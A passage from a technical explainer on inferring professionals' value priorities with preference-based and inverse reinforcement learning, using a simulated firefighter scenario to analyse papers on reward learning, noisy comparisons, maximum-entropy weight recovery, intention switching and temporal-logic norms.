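$$\mathbf w\cdot\hat{\mathbf R}(\tau)=b\,(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R(\tau))+\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf K.$$

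Every trajectory's weighted total gets the same scaling and shift, so the ranking of trajectories doesn't change. The shift in $\mathbf K$ may differ between values, but the scale factor $b$ must be the same for all of them. Halving professionalism alone breaks this condition, which is why the threshold moved from 0.64 to 0.78.

The last proposition is about how many trajectories the experts need to compare. If the true reward is a weighted sum of $p$ features, the strengths are again exact and the loss is fully minimised, then $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover the reward exactly, even for unseen trajectories. This is because $p+1$ trajectories give $p$ independent differences, which are enough to find the $p$ unknown weights. In the road network that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use as their other test, each road segment has three features (fuel use, discomfort and travel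 time), so four routes could be enough.

The trajectories can be arranged in a table with one row each, a column for each feature's total, and a column of ones. In the proposition, "well-chosen" means that no column is a weighted sum of the others (in technical terms, the matrix has rank $p+1$).

The firefighter test can't meet this requirement, even setting aside its nonlinear reward. The network receives each feature as a set of binary inputs, such as one for "equipment ready" and one for "equipment not ready". Exactly one of these two is 1 at each step, and every trajectory has 50 steps, so their two columns always add up to 50. Dividing that sum by 50 gives the column of ones.

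Adding 0.1 to the score of every action would raise every total by 5, so no comparison could reveal the change. The ranking stays correct as long as all trajectories have the same length. But in the version of the simulation where an episode ends once the job is done, the same bonus would reward the firefighter for taking longer.

### The firefighter test

For the test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from a pool of 9,000 trajectories. A simulated firefighter produced the trajectories, choosing a random action 80% of the time and otherwise the best action for the value in question. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

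They then took 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned scores ranked each pair in the same order as the true scores, using six sets of weights. They treated totals within 0.04 as ties, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons. Average agreement ranged from 98.7%, with all the weight on proximity, to 99.5%, with all of it on professionalism. On the road network, where the rewards really are linear, agreement was 100% over 7,000 comparisons.

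In both tests, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed every $y$ from the true reward instead of asking people to compare anything, so the labels contained no mistakes, rounding or changes of mind. The firefighter network was also designed to output values from −1 to 1, exactly the range of the true scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues credit this for the match in scale, but designers working with real experts would have no true range to copy.

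The test used the larger building, with 1,200 states and 7 actions. The table in the main text lists only the features and actions of the original 400-state version, but the appendix adds the floor level and the two actions for changing floors. The larger building presumably has three floors, since 1,200 is three times 400.

None of the printed rules depends on the floor, so the extra states may not make the problem much harder. Moving between floors scores 0 on both values, while any other action scores −1 once it has become pointless. Every run lasts 50 actions, so a firefighter who has put out the fire, emptied the building and made every preparation can avoid losing points only by moving between floors.

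This affects how to interpret the 98.7%. When most actions are random, many of the differences between trajectories probably come from the number of pointless actions and how early the firefighter was incapacitated. Those differences are large and easy to learn. A department would want to know how well the network compares two competent trajectories that differ in one debatable step, but the test results don't include a separate figure for such pairs.

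The 10,000 comparisons are also a generous amount of data for learning 8,400 scores (1,200 states times 7 actions), many of which are identical. That is far more than most fire services could ask of their instructors.

### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts get tired, misread a recording or change their minds. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, model such answers with the Bradley-Terry formula in its usual role, as a probability:

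$$P(\tau\text{ preferred to }\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf R(\tau)-\mathbf R(\tau'))}}.$$

The number $\eta$ measures how consistent the expert is. At a high $\eta$, the expert nearly always picks the better trajectory, and at 0, the expert picks either one with equal probability. The expert compares the trajectories overall, and the algorithm takes the reward vectors as given, so it learns only the weights. But the same mathematics applies to a grounding that is linear in its features, with features in place of values.

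Cherukuri and Lala claim that the number of comparisons needed is of the order of

$$\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Halving the error would then take four times as many comparisons. The printed proof supports less than this. It requires the error in the loss to be of the order of $\epsilon^2$, and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that error, which gives $1/\epsilon^4$ and makes halving the error sixteen times as expensive. The faster rate is normal for this kind of regression under favourable conditions, so the claim may still be correct.

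Their main experiment used a toy thermostat that trades energy efficiency against comfort, with simulated noisy answers. The true weights were 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for comfort, and the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. The estimates ranked the two values correctly but put the ratio of comfort to efficiency at 3.3 instead of 2.3. Ordinary logistic regression found the weights almost as well, with a total error of 0.139 compared with 0.136 for their method. Random weights had an error of 0.354.

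This kind of inconsistency can be useful because we can use it to estimate how strong a preference is, which we can't do from a single yes or no. If an instructor compares the same pair many times and prefers the first trajectory 73% of the time, the formula implies a difference of 1, the same as between the ratings of 4 and 3. But this holds only for $\eta=1$; an instructor with $\eta=2$ would choose the first trajectory 88% of the time for the same difference. We can estimate only the product of $\eta$ and the difference from the answers alone, so if instructors are more consistent about professionalism than about proximity, the professionalism scores will be stretched relative to the proximity scores and the weights will again be wrong.

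Noise also weakens the chain argument. Suppose the difference reported in each answer is off by about 0.5, independently of the others. Across a chain of 25 comparisons, the typical error in the estimated difference between the two ends is about 2.5. A dataset should therefore link trajectories by many short routes, even though one long chain satisfies the proposition. Cherukuri and Lala also warn that people often give feedback on similar or redundant trajectories, which may leave some weights undetermined however many answers there are.

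This applies only to random error. If every instructor underestimates the danger of poor visibility, the network will learn the same mistake, and more comparisons will reinforce it.

### Comparing on several values at once

Asking about one value at a time multiplies the questions, so it would be easier to ask experts which trajectory is better overall. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a learner could recover from such answers. The expert may prefer either trajectory, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as evidence that each trajectory is better in some respect, whereas researchers commonly discard undecided answers as irrational. For example, a firefighter could reasonably call the cautious protocol and the quick rescue incomparable.

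In this model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With two values, the score for "the first is better" is the average of the first trajectory's leads over the second on those values. The score for "incomparable" grows with the gap between the two leads. If the first trajectory leads by 3 on both values, its preference score is 3 and there is no gap. If it leads by 3 on one and trails by 3 on the other, the preference scores for both trajectories are 0 and the gap is 6, so "incomparable" is the likely answer unless the expert is very insensitive to conflict between the values.

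Even if experts follow this model exactly and compare a rich enough set of pairs, the learner can't fully recover the scores for each value. It can recover the sum of the scores. With two values, it can also recover the individual scores, but it can't tell which scores belong to which value, and it knows the size of the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well. Medicine has four principles, so under this model a hospital that asked doctors only which treatment was better overall could not learn how treatments score on autonomy.

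The model also has no separate priority weights. It adds the scores as they are, so a value that matters more to the expert has larger scores, and each score reflects both grounding and priority.

Computation is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training can settle on a solution that is only locally best. Their bound on the resulting error contains a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For problems with two values, they give a procedure that finds the best solution overall. Their results are theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world.

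These limits are a strong reason to ask about each value separately. Drago and colleagues list several recent methods that do so, and note that this effectively turns a multi-objective problem into single-objective ones. This is an advantage for a profession whose code already names its values. The instructor knows that the question is about professionalism, so the learner cannot confuse it with proximity, and priorities among the values do not affect the scores.

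The instructor needs to judge professionalism on a single scale, separately from other values. That may be difficult when the value has parts, since one trajectory might follow procedure more closely while the other protects the firefighter better. In the scheme of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the instructor's closest option is $y=0.5$, which would teach the network that the two are equally professional. If instructors often find trajectories incomparable on a single value, the department should probably split that value in two before training a network to score either part.

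## Recovering a professional's priorities from demonstrations

Once a department has scores for each value, it can estimate how much each value matters to a particular firefighter. A single choice only narrows a weight to a range. If a firefighter who always chooses the option that best fits their priorities picks the quick rescue over the cautious protocol at the moderate fire, their weight on professionalism, $w_1$, is below about 0.64. Watching the same choice a hundred times doesn't narrow the range further, because such a firefighter would make that choice every time with any weight in the range.

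Observing the firefighter at a different fire can narrow the range of possible values for $w_1$. If visibility is good at the next moderate fire, the firefighter can either contain the fire and then evacuate everyone, or evacuate everyone and then put the fire out. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' scoring table for the scenario of Osman and colleagues, containing the fire first earns a discounted total of 2.53 for professionalism and 1.31 for proximity, while evacuating first earns 1.00 and 2.67. (These totals leave out the factor $1-\gamma=0.3$, which earlier scaled the scores to between −1 and 1.) Containing the fire first has the higher weighted total when $w_1$ is above 0.47. A firefighter who chose the quick rescue in the smoke but contained the fire first in clear conditions must therefore have a $w_1$ between 0.47 and 0.64.

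This narrowing has a limit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same 400-state building and finds five value systems whose policies form the convex part of the Pareto front. If there are no others, even a perfectly consistent firefighter's behaviour shows only which of five ranges their weight falls in.

The assumption of perfect consistency also fails when someone makes different choices in identical situations. Suppose a firefighter picks the quick rescue at eight out of ten identical fires and the cautious protocol at the other two. The only weight that permits both choices is 0.64, where the two options tie. The method would infer the same weight for a firefighter who split the fires five and five, so it ignores how often the firefighter chose each option, which is the most informative part of the record.

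Osman and colleagues propose totalling a trainee's scores over a simulated incident to help the trainee and the training officer see which values the trainee puts first. The totals are useful feedback on the run, but they can't replace the weights because they also depend on the fire. In an empty building, a firefighter devoted to proximity has nobody to evacuate and will score low on proximity whatever they do. Inferring a priority therefore requires comparing what the firefighter did with what they could have done.

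### Better courses, more often

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes that comparison without assuming that experts are perfect. It assumes that an expert takes better courses of action exponentially more often:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf R(\tau')}},$$

where $\mathbf R(\tau)$ holds the trajectory's total for each value and the sum runs over every trajectory the expert could have produced. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. An expert takes a course 2.7 times as often as another if its weighted total is 1 point higher, and 7.4 times as often if it is 2 points higher.

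The name comes from one way of deriving the formula. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose we know only an expert's average total for each value. Many distributions over trajectories have those averages, and choosing the one with the highest entropy adds the fewest assumptions. When actions have predictable effects, as in the burning building, that distribution has exactly the form above. The priority weights are the Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that make the distribution match the expert's averages.

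The firefighter who chose the quick rescue at eight fires out of ten makes a good example. The cautious protocol has totals of 2.77 for professionalism and 0.41 for proximity, and the quick rescue has 1.59 and 2.47. If the weights sum to 1, the quick rescue's lead is

$$\bigl[1.59w_1+2.47(1-w_1)\bigr]-\bigl[2.77w_1+0.41(1-w_1)\bigr]\approx 2.06-3.24w_1.$$

Under the formula, this lead equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing the quick rescue. The observed odds are 8 to 2, so

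$$2.06-3.24w_1=\ln 4\approx 1.39,\qquad w_1\approx 0.21.$$

The record now gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the extra precision comes from the assumption about how often people take the worse option. If this firefighter were twice as consistent as assumed, the same record would give an estimate of 0.42.

The formula also makes experts' choices rather erratic at this scale. A firefighter who cared only about proximity would still pick the cautious protocol 11% of the time, and one who cared only about professionalism would pick the quick rescue 23% of the time. If someone chose the quick rescue at all ten fires, no weight between 0 and 1 would predict that choice every time, and the best estimate would be 0.

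Ten fires is also a small sample. The estimate of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.24, so the record is compatible with anything from 0 to nearly 0.7. A record of 80 quick rescues in 100 fires would give the same estimate with a standard error of about 0.08.

### From two protocols to a whole building

Nobody can list every trajectory in a realistic problem. In the larger building that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use, a firefighter has 7 actions and takes 50 of them, which allows about $10^{42}$ sequences. They adapt a 2015 algorithm by Wulfmeier and colleagues, which works with states and actions instead of whole trajectories. The original is called "deep" because it learns the reward with a neural network, but here the network has only two numbers to learn, one weight per value. It proceeds as follows:

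1. Start from a guess at the weights and add the value scores into one reward, $R(s,a)=w_1R_1(s,a)+w_2R_2(s,a)$.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for that reward, meaning the one that favours better actions exponentially instead of always taking the best.
3. Calculate how often this policy would visit each state and take each action there over 50 steps.
4. Compare these visits with the expert's and adjust the weights.
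5. Repeat until the visits match.

The second step resembles ordinary planning. Working backwards from the end of the incident, the algorithm gives each action a long-run worth $Q(s,a)$, which is its immediate reward plus the expected worth of the next state. The worth of a state is

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

and the policy takes action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. An ordinary planner would use the largest $Q$ in place of this logarithm. The soft version gives every action some chance, and the chance grows with the worth of what follows.

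The adjustment in step 4 looks complicated in the published algorithm, because it sums over every state and action. But each difference in visits is multiplied by the score for the value in question, and the sum of those products is simply a difference in totals. For each value $i$, the update amounts to

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\lambda\,\bigl(\text{expert's average total}_i-\text{learner's average total}_i\bigr),$$

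where $\lambda$ is a small step size. If the expert serves proximity better than the learner's current policy does, the weight on proximity goes up.

In the example with two protocols, a learner that starts from equal weights predicts the quick rescue at 61% of fires, which gives average totals of 2.06 for professionalism and 1.67 for proximity. The averages in the firefighter's record are 1.83 and 2.06, so the learner lowers the weight on professionalism and raises the one on proximity. If it keeps their sum at 1, the two sets of averages match when the professionalism weight $w_1$ falls to 0.21.

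The printed algorithm doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. With only two options, this would be a problem because many pairs of weights produce the same 80%. A whole building offers enough options to tell a change of priorities from a change in consistency, so leaving the sum free is helpful there. An expert twice as consistent as assumed would have weights that sum to 2, and dividing both by their sum would still give the right priorities.

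### Six simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated firefighters with known weights, repeating each experiment ten times. They ran it with both the true value scores and the scores their networks had learned from comparisons. With the true scores, it recovered all six pairs of weights to three decimal places. The table lists the weights recovered with the learned scores, the average totals of the simulated experts (each over 1,000 runs of 50 actions), and the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories that the recovered reward ranked correctly.

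| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Recovered weights | Expert's professionalism | Expert's proximity | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 4.26 | 3.51 | 99.2% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 4.40 | 3.42 | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 4.53 | 3.28 | 99.3% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 4.64 | 3.15 | 99.6% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 4.78 | 3.05 | 99.4% |
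| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 99.4% |

No weight is off by more than 0.002. This is an important result for the two-stage approach, since small errors in the learned scores could have turned into large errors in the weights, and in this building they did not. (In the road network, where sustainability and efficiency tend to rise and fall together, some of the recovered weights were well off.)

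The last column adds less information than it seems to. The recovered weights are almost exact, so nearly all the remaining mistakes must come from the learned scores, and the previous section's test already measured those.

More surprisingly, the middle columns show that a firefighter who cares only about professionalism scores on average just 0.63 points higher on it than one who doesn't care about it at all, and only 0.60 points lower on proximity. The spread that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report beside each average suggests that runs by the same firefighter vary by a little over 1 point, so one run hardly distinguishes the two extremes.

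This is mostly because the simulated experts follow soft-optimal policies, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopted to capture the uncertainty of the situation. No action scores more than 1, and a course of action worth half a point more than another is less than twice as likely to be chosen, so these firefighters only moderately favour actions that match their values.

Matching an expert's totals is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the expert's priorities. A learner that gave all six firefighters equal weights would come within about 0.3 points of every total in the table. The match in visits is also hard to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report an average difference below 0.005 per combination of state and action. But 50 actions spread over 8,400 combinations average only 0.006 visits each, so if their printed formula is what they computed, a difference of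 0.005 would be large. The recovered weights are much better evidence of the experts' priorities than either match.

### Exact policies and finite records

The algorithm can recover weights to within 0.002, even when behaviour barely changes, because it never had to estimate the behaviour from a sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had built the experts, so they calculated each expert's visits directly from its policy. They note that with real people, someone would have to estimate the visits from recorded trajectories. The learner also had the right model of how its experts choose, because the same procedure generated both policies.

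One can estimate roughly what finite records would do to the result. In a maximum-entropy model with weights that sum to 1, the gap between the two average totals changes with $w_1$ at a rate equal to the variance of that gap from run to run. The same variance determines how much each run contributes to the estimate. In the table, the gap grows from 0.75 to 1.98, a change of 1.23 as $w_1$ goes from 0 to 1. The standard error from $n$ recorded runs is therefore about

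$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.23\,n}}\approx\frac{0.9}{\sqrt n}.$$

This comes to 0.29 for 10 runs, 0.06 for 200 and 0.02 for 2,000. Reducing the error to 0.002 would take about 200,000 runs.

A department rarely needs that much precision, but it might want to know whether two officers have different priorities. If their true weights on professionalism were 0.4 and 0.6, it would need about 160 recorded incidents from each for the difference to be twice its standard error. These figures would change for real firefighters, who are presumably less erratic than the simulated ones, and the calculation assumes the value scores are known. Still, it suggests that the experiment tested whether the algorithm works in principle, and that getting enough data is likely to be a serious obstacle in practice.

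*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to realistic records. It simulates three firefighters for each of its five value systems and samples 200 trajectories from each policy. It makes 80% of the trajectories rational, though even in those the firefighter occasionally takes a random action. Two hundred incidents per person is still a lot for a fire service, but the learner at least has to learn from a sample.

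### Training a model to read the weights

The maximum-entropy algorithm has to solve the whole decision problem again each time it adjusts the weights, and it starts from scratch for each new expert. This takes little computation in a building with 1,200 states, but it could take a very long time in larger problems, where each solution requires training an agent.

*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) presents dynamic weight-based preference inference, a method that does most of the computation in advance. It first trains an agent that can act on any set of weights over the objectives. The agent then acts out many weightings in simulation, and a neural network learns to infer the weights from the resulting behaviour. Inferring a new person's weights then takes a single pass through the network. The method is called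 "dynamic" because the agent can switch between weightings. It assumes that the demonstrator's own weights stay fixed, unlike the similarly named Dynamic Preference Inference in *Learning What Matters Now*, which tracks weights that change with the context.

The network receives only a summary of the trajectories, usually the total for each value averaged over 100 demonstrations, and outputs a set of weights. Training minimises the squared difference between these weights and the ones the agent used. No human has to supply training data or answer questions.

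People make mistakes, so Lu and colleagues make half of the training demonstrations imperfect. An experienced person who makes a mistake usually does something nearly as good as the best action, so completely random errors would be unrealistic. The agent instead discards its worst options and picks among the rest with probabilities that depend on how good they are, often choosing the second- or third-best action.

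They tested the method in three small simulated worlds:

- In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses among ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. There are two weights, for time and for treasure.
- In Traffic, an agent collects two items while cars move along a road. There are five weights, including one for obeying the rule against stepping onto the road.
- In Item Gathering, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent and may help or hinder it. There are six weights, and the one on the other agent's success can be negative.

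Two earlier methods served as comparisons. Both guess a set of weights, train an agent on it, compare the agent's totals with the demonstrator's, and guess again. The new method was between 50% and 95% faster, even counting its training. In Deep Sea Treasure, it got every inference right. In Traffic, its error was 95% lower than one earlier method's and 98% lower than the other's, and in Item Gathering it was about 75% lower than both. Of the three, only the new method recovered the negative weight of an agent that tried to hinder its neighbour.

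These comparisons give the new method some advantage. Half of the test demonstrations were imperfect, and Lu and colleagues say that neither of the earlier methods was designed for imperfect demonstrations. The new method had trained on the same mixture, produced by the same kind of agent. The results therefore show robustness to a type of mistake that was in the training data, but firefighters may make other types. Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with maximum-entropy inference.

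### What counts as the right weight

Lu and colleagues test whether the inferred weights reproduce the behaviour. In Deep Sea Treasure, they count an inference as correct if the weights fall in the range that would lead an agent to the same treasure as the true ones. In the other two worlds, where they don't know the ranges, they measure how far the totals earned under the inferred weights are from those earned under the true ones.

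This is reasonable, since behaviour may contain no finer information, but it affects how to interpret the answer. Suppose someone trained such a network on evenly spaced weights in a world where the only options were the quick rescue and the cautious protocol, with no imperfect demonstrations. Every weight on professionalism below 0.64 would produce the quick rescue and therefore the same totals. The training data would pair that one input with dozens of different correct weights, and the network would minimise its squared error by outputting their average, about 0.32. That estimate would reflect the designer's choice of training weights as much as the firefighter's priorities.

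Lu and colleagues support their use of a neural network with a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, here one from totals to weights. But when a range of weights produces the same totals, there is no single function to approximate.

By their standard, an estimate of 0.32 would count as correct for a firefighter whose true weight was 0.6, because both weights lead to the quick rescue. But at the clear-visibility fire described at the start of this section, where the threshold is 0.47, an agent with a weight of 0.32 would evacuate first, while the firefighter would contain the fire first. A department that wants to predict what someone will do at the next fire, or to compare two colleagues, needs an accurate estimate of the weight.

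Lu and colleagues also tried summarising a demonstration by how often the agent visited each location instead of by the totals. Totals worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, locations worked better in Traffic, and the results in Item Gathering were similar. (In their discussion, they say that totals were more effective in all three worlds, which contradicts these results.) Their explanation for Traffic is plausible. When cars move unpredictably, two agents with the same priorities can end up with very different totals, but the places they go still reflect what they were trying to do. Luck also plays a large part in who gets out of a real fire, which is an argument for recording what firefighters did and not only how the incident ended.

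Their reference list includes a 2024 application of preference inference to home energy management. *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also from the University of Galway, instead uses demonstrations to speed up the training of agents with several objectives, matching each demonstration to likely weights in the process.

*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) combines parts of both approaches. It also uses a policy that accepts any weights, but it searches for the weights that make the person's recorded actions most likely under that policy, rather than using a second network to guess them. This avoids training a new agent for each guess. Because the method looks at individual actions, it can also use information that two totals for a whole incident would leave out.

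## Rules, exceptions and priorities that depend on the situation

The methods described so far give each firefighter a single set of weights that applies in every situation. Many firefighters would presumably say that whether rescue or their own safety comes first depends on the fire. They might mean that their priorities stay the same while the fire changes what each action achieves, or that the priorities themselves change, so that safety counts for less once a fire becomes severe.

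### The same weights or different ones

Fires in the published simulation never grow by themselves, so this hypothetical example considers one firefighter's choice at each intensity separately, from 1 (low) to 5 (severe). People are inside, visibility is poor and the equipment is not ready. The firefighter gives professionalism a weight of 0.7 and proximity 0.3, and considers only the scores for the next action. Evacuating has a weighted score of 0.86 at intensity 1, 0.72 at 2, 0.58 at 3 and 0.30 at 5. Containing the fire scores 0.62 at every intensity. The firefighter therefore evacuates at the two lowest intensities and contains the fire at the others. The weights stay the same at every intensity, although an onlooker might think that the firefighter puts people first in small fires and safety first in large ones.

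To detect a change in weights, we need a choice whose scores do not depend on the fire's intensity. Suppose everyone is out, visibility is good and the equipment is ready. Containing the fire then scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, and aggressive suppression scores 0.6 and 0.5. Containing has the higher weighted score when professionalism's weight is above 0.6. A firefighter who contains a low fire and suppresses a severe one therefore seems to give professionalism a weight above 0.6 in the low fire and below 0.6 in the severe one.

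This inference needs care if the firefighter plans ahead, because suppression removes two levels of intensity and containment only one. With equal weights and the usual discount factor of 0.7, the best plan under the published rules is to contain the fire until intensity 1 and then suppress it. A learner that used only immediate scores would infer that the weight started above 0.6 and then fell below it, although the true weight stayed at 0.5. Containing at intensity 1 and suppressing at intensity 5 is much better evidence that the weight changes, because no fixed weight makes that combination best, even for someone who plans ahead.

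More generally, one can separately estimate the ranges of weights that fit a person's choices in small fires and in severe ones. If the ranges overlap, a fixed weight explains both sets of choices. If they don't, something has changed between the two situations, though not necessarily the weights.

People's behavior could change between situations because they look further ahead in some than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models this in a highway driving task with 47 participants. The learned policies with deeper foresight slowed down more, sped up less, and crashed less often when run on their own. An observer who assumed a fixed planning depth could easily mistake deeper foresight for a greater concern for safety.

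The expert may also know something that is missing from the record. For example, a firefighter who suddenly takes more risks may have heard on the radio that a child is inside. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated navigation tasks in which a hidden context determines whether the expert goes left or right. Its method learns how far the reward would have to shift to explain those choices.

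The grounding may also depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must keep away from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one. The person's preference for safety over efficiency is the same in both cases, but the stove's heat changes how much distance matters for safety. The method learns this effect by asking people in which of two scenes the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove.

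Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a firefighter judges the danger of severe fires differently (a different grounding) or gives that danger a different weight, but comparisons on danger alone can. Training may help if the firefighter misjudges the danger, but whether danger should count for less in severe fires is a matter of policy.

In simulated robot tasks, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. However, the simulated users judged scenes by the same structure that the method assumes, which gives it an advantage. In a study with 12 people, participants could also teach the system their own contextual preferences.

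### Learning when priorities switch

If the weights really change with the situation, a rule can select them. For example, professionalism might have a weight of 0.3 when the fire is at intensity 4 or above and someone is inside, and 0.7 otherwise. Within each kind of situation, the reward is still a weighted sum that a fire chief can read. A single weight of 0.5 would describe this firefighter badly, since it predicts that they would suppress even the smallest fire in an empty building.

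Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose context-dependent weights as future work. They imagine a driver who generally prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. They would like to express the conditions as rules or decision trees and find out whether a learner can infer where each context begins and ends. A network that combined the values nonlinearly could also represent such behaviour, but they think it would seriously harm interpretability.

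Researchers have already made progress on detecting switches. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, assume that an expert has several intentions, each with its own reward, and pursues one of them at each step. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, estimates how likely each intention is. The method then combines that estimate with the action the expert took:

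$$P(\text{intention }k)=\frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the network's estimate of the probability of intention $k$, and $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ is the probability that someone with that intention would take action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the network assigns 0.7 to a careful intention and 0.3 to an urgent one, and the firefighter then suppresses the fire aggressively. If careful firefighters do this 20% of the time and urgent ones 60%, the products are 0.14 and 0.18, so the probability of the urgent intention rises from 30% to 56%. The algorithm uses these updated probabilities to train the network, then refits each intention's reward with every step weighted by them, and repeats both updates.

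The running summary lets a switch between intentions depend on history. In one test, a simulated agent on a 5 × 5 grid became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. Sheng and colleagues' method predicted the agent's held-out behaviour slightly better than an earlier method in which the next intention depends only on the present one. Firefighters may likewise become more likely to give up on reaching someone after several failed attempts.

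They also used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a maze of 127 locations in the dark. With three intentions, the method found one reward for seeking water, one for going home and one for exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for a rival method. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the method gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 0.52, while the rival gave them 0.48. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, the method found phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

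These phases are closer to stages of a task than to changes in priority. A firefighter who coordinates, enters and carries someone out might go through three "intentions" while the weights on professionalism and proximity stay constant. The method also learns each reward from scratch instead of reweighting named values, and its switch is a network with about 50,000 parameters, which no one could read as a rule. A department could fit a short decision tree to the network's output and measure how much predictive accuracy is lost.

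The number of intentions is also partly a matter of choice. Sheng and colleagues chose three because held-out predictions kept improving as they added intentions but the gains levelled off after three, and because using three allowed comparison with earlier work. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to infer the number from the data, but assigns one mode of behaviour to each trajectory. That would suit a firefighter who treats house fires and factory fires differently, but not one whose priorities change during an incident. In economics, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses discrete switches to model people who repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

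At the other extreme, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) infers weights only for the moment of a single driving decision. This may help to explain one lane change, but if every decision can have its own weights, a model can fit almost any record afterwards and predict very little. Each extra context also leaves less data for the others. By the rough formula in the previous section, 200 incidents give a standard error of about 0.06 for one weight. If they are divided evenly among four contexts, the error for each context is about 0.13.

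### Norms written in temporal logic

Many professional rules concern the order and timing of actions, which weights describe poorly. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. It has an operator $\mathbf G$ for "now and at every later step", $\mathbf F$ for "now or at some later step" and $\mathbf U$ for "until". Two norms for a firefighter could be

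$$\mathbf G(\text{enter}\rightarrow\text{ready})\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbf G(\neg\,\text{occupied}).$$

In words, never enter without ready equipment, and leave no one inside. If someone is inside and the equipment is not ready, nothing the firefighter does can satisfy both norms at every step. To choose among imperfect options, Kasenberg and Scheutz allow an agent to suspend a norm at some steps and pay for each. The violation cost of a trajectory $\tau$ under a norm $\varphi$ is

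$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau)=\min_J\sum_{t\in J}\gamma^t,$$

where $J$ is a set of steps that one could delete so that the rest of the trajectory satisfies the norm. The total cost is a weighted sum over norms, and the agent tries to minimise its expected value.

Suppose one person is inside and preparing the equipment takes one step. If the firefighter enters at once, he or she breaks each norm for one step, and the total penalty is $w_E+w_P$, where $w_E$ is the weight on the equipment norm and $w_P$ the weight on leaving no one inside. If the firefighter prepares first, the equipment norm holds but the person stays inside for two steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.7$, the penalty is $1.7w_P$. Entering at once is better when $w_E<0.7w_P$, or $w_E<0.41$ if the weights sum to 1.

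If preparation takes three steps, the threshold rises to about 0.61. A firefighter who would wait one step for equipment but not three must have a $w_E$ between 0.41 and 0.61. When $w_E$ is above 0.70, the equipment norm works as an absolute rule in this conflict. Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting, so no delay is long enough to justify entering unprepared.

How a norm is written matters as much as its weight. If we wrote "leave no one inside" as $\mathbf F(\neg\,\text{occupied})$, a slow rescue would incur no penalty if it eventually succeeded. With $\mathbf G(\neg\,\text{occupied})$, leaving four people inside would incur no greater penalty than leaving one, because the penalty depends on the number of steps, not the number of people. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that how serious a real moral violation is probably does not depend mainly on how long it lasts, and they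 think their approach could accommodate other measures.

Temporal logic can also express the duty to report to the incident commander before entering, which earlier required an extra state variable. Software translates each norm into a small automaton that tracks the history the norm depends on, and the agent plans over the physical state combined with the automata's states.

#### Inferring the weights of norms

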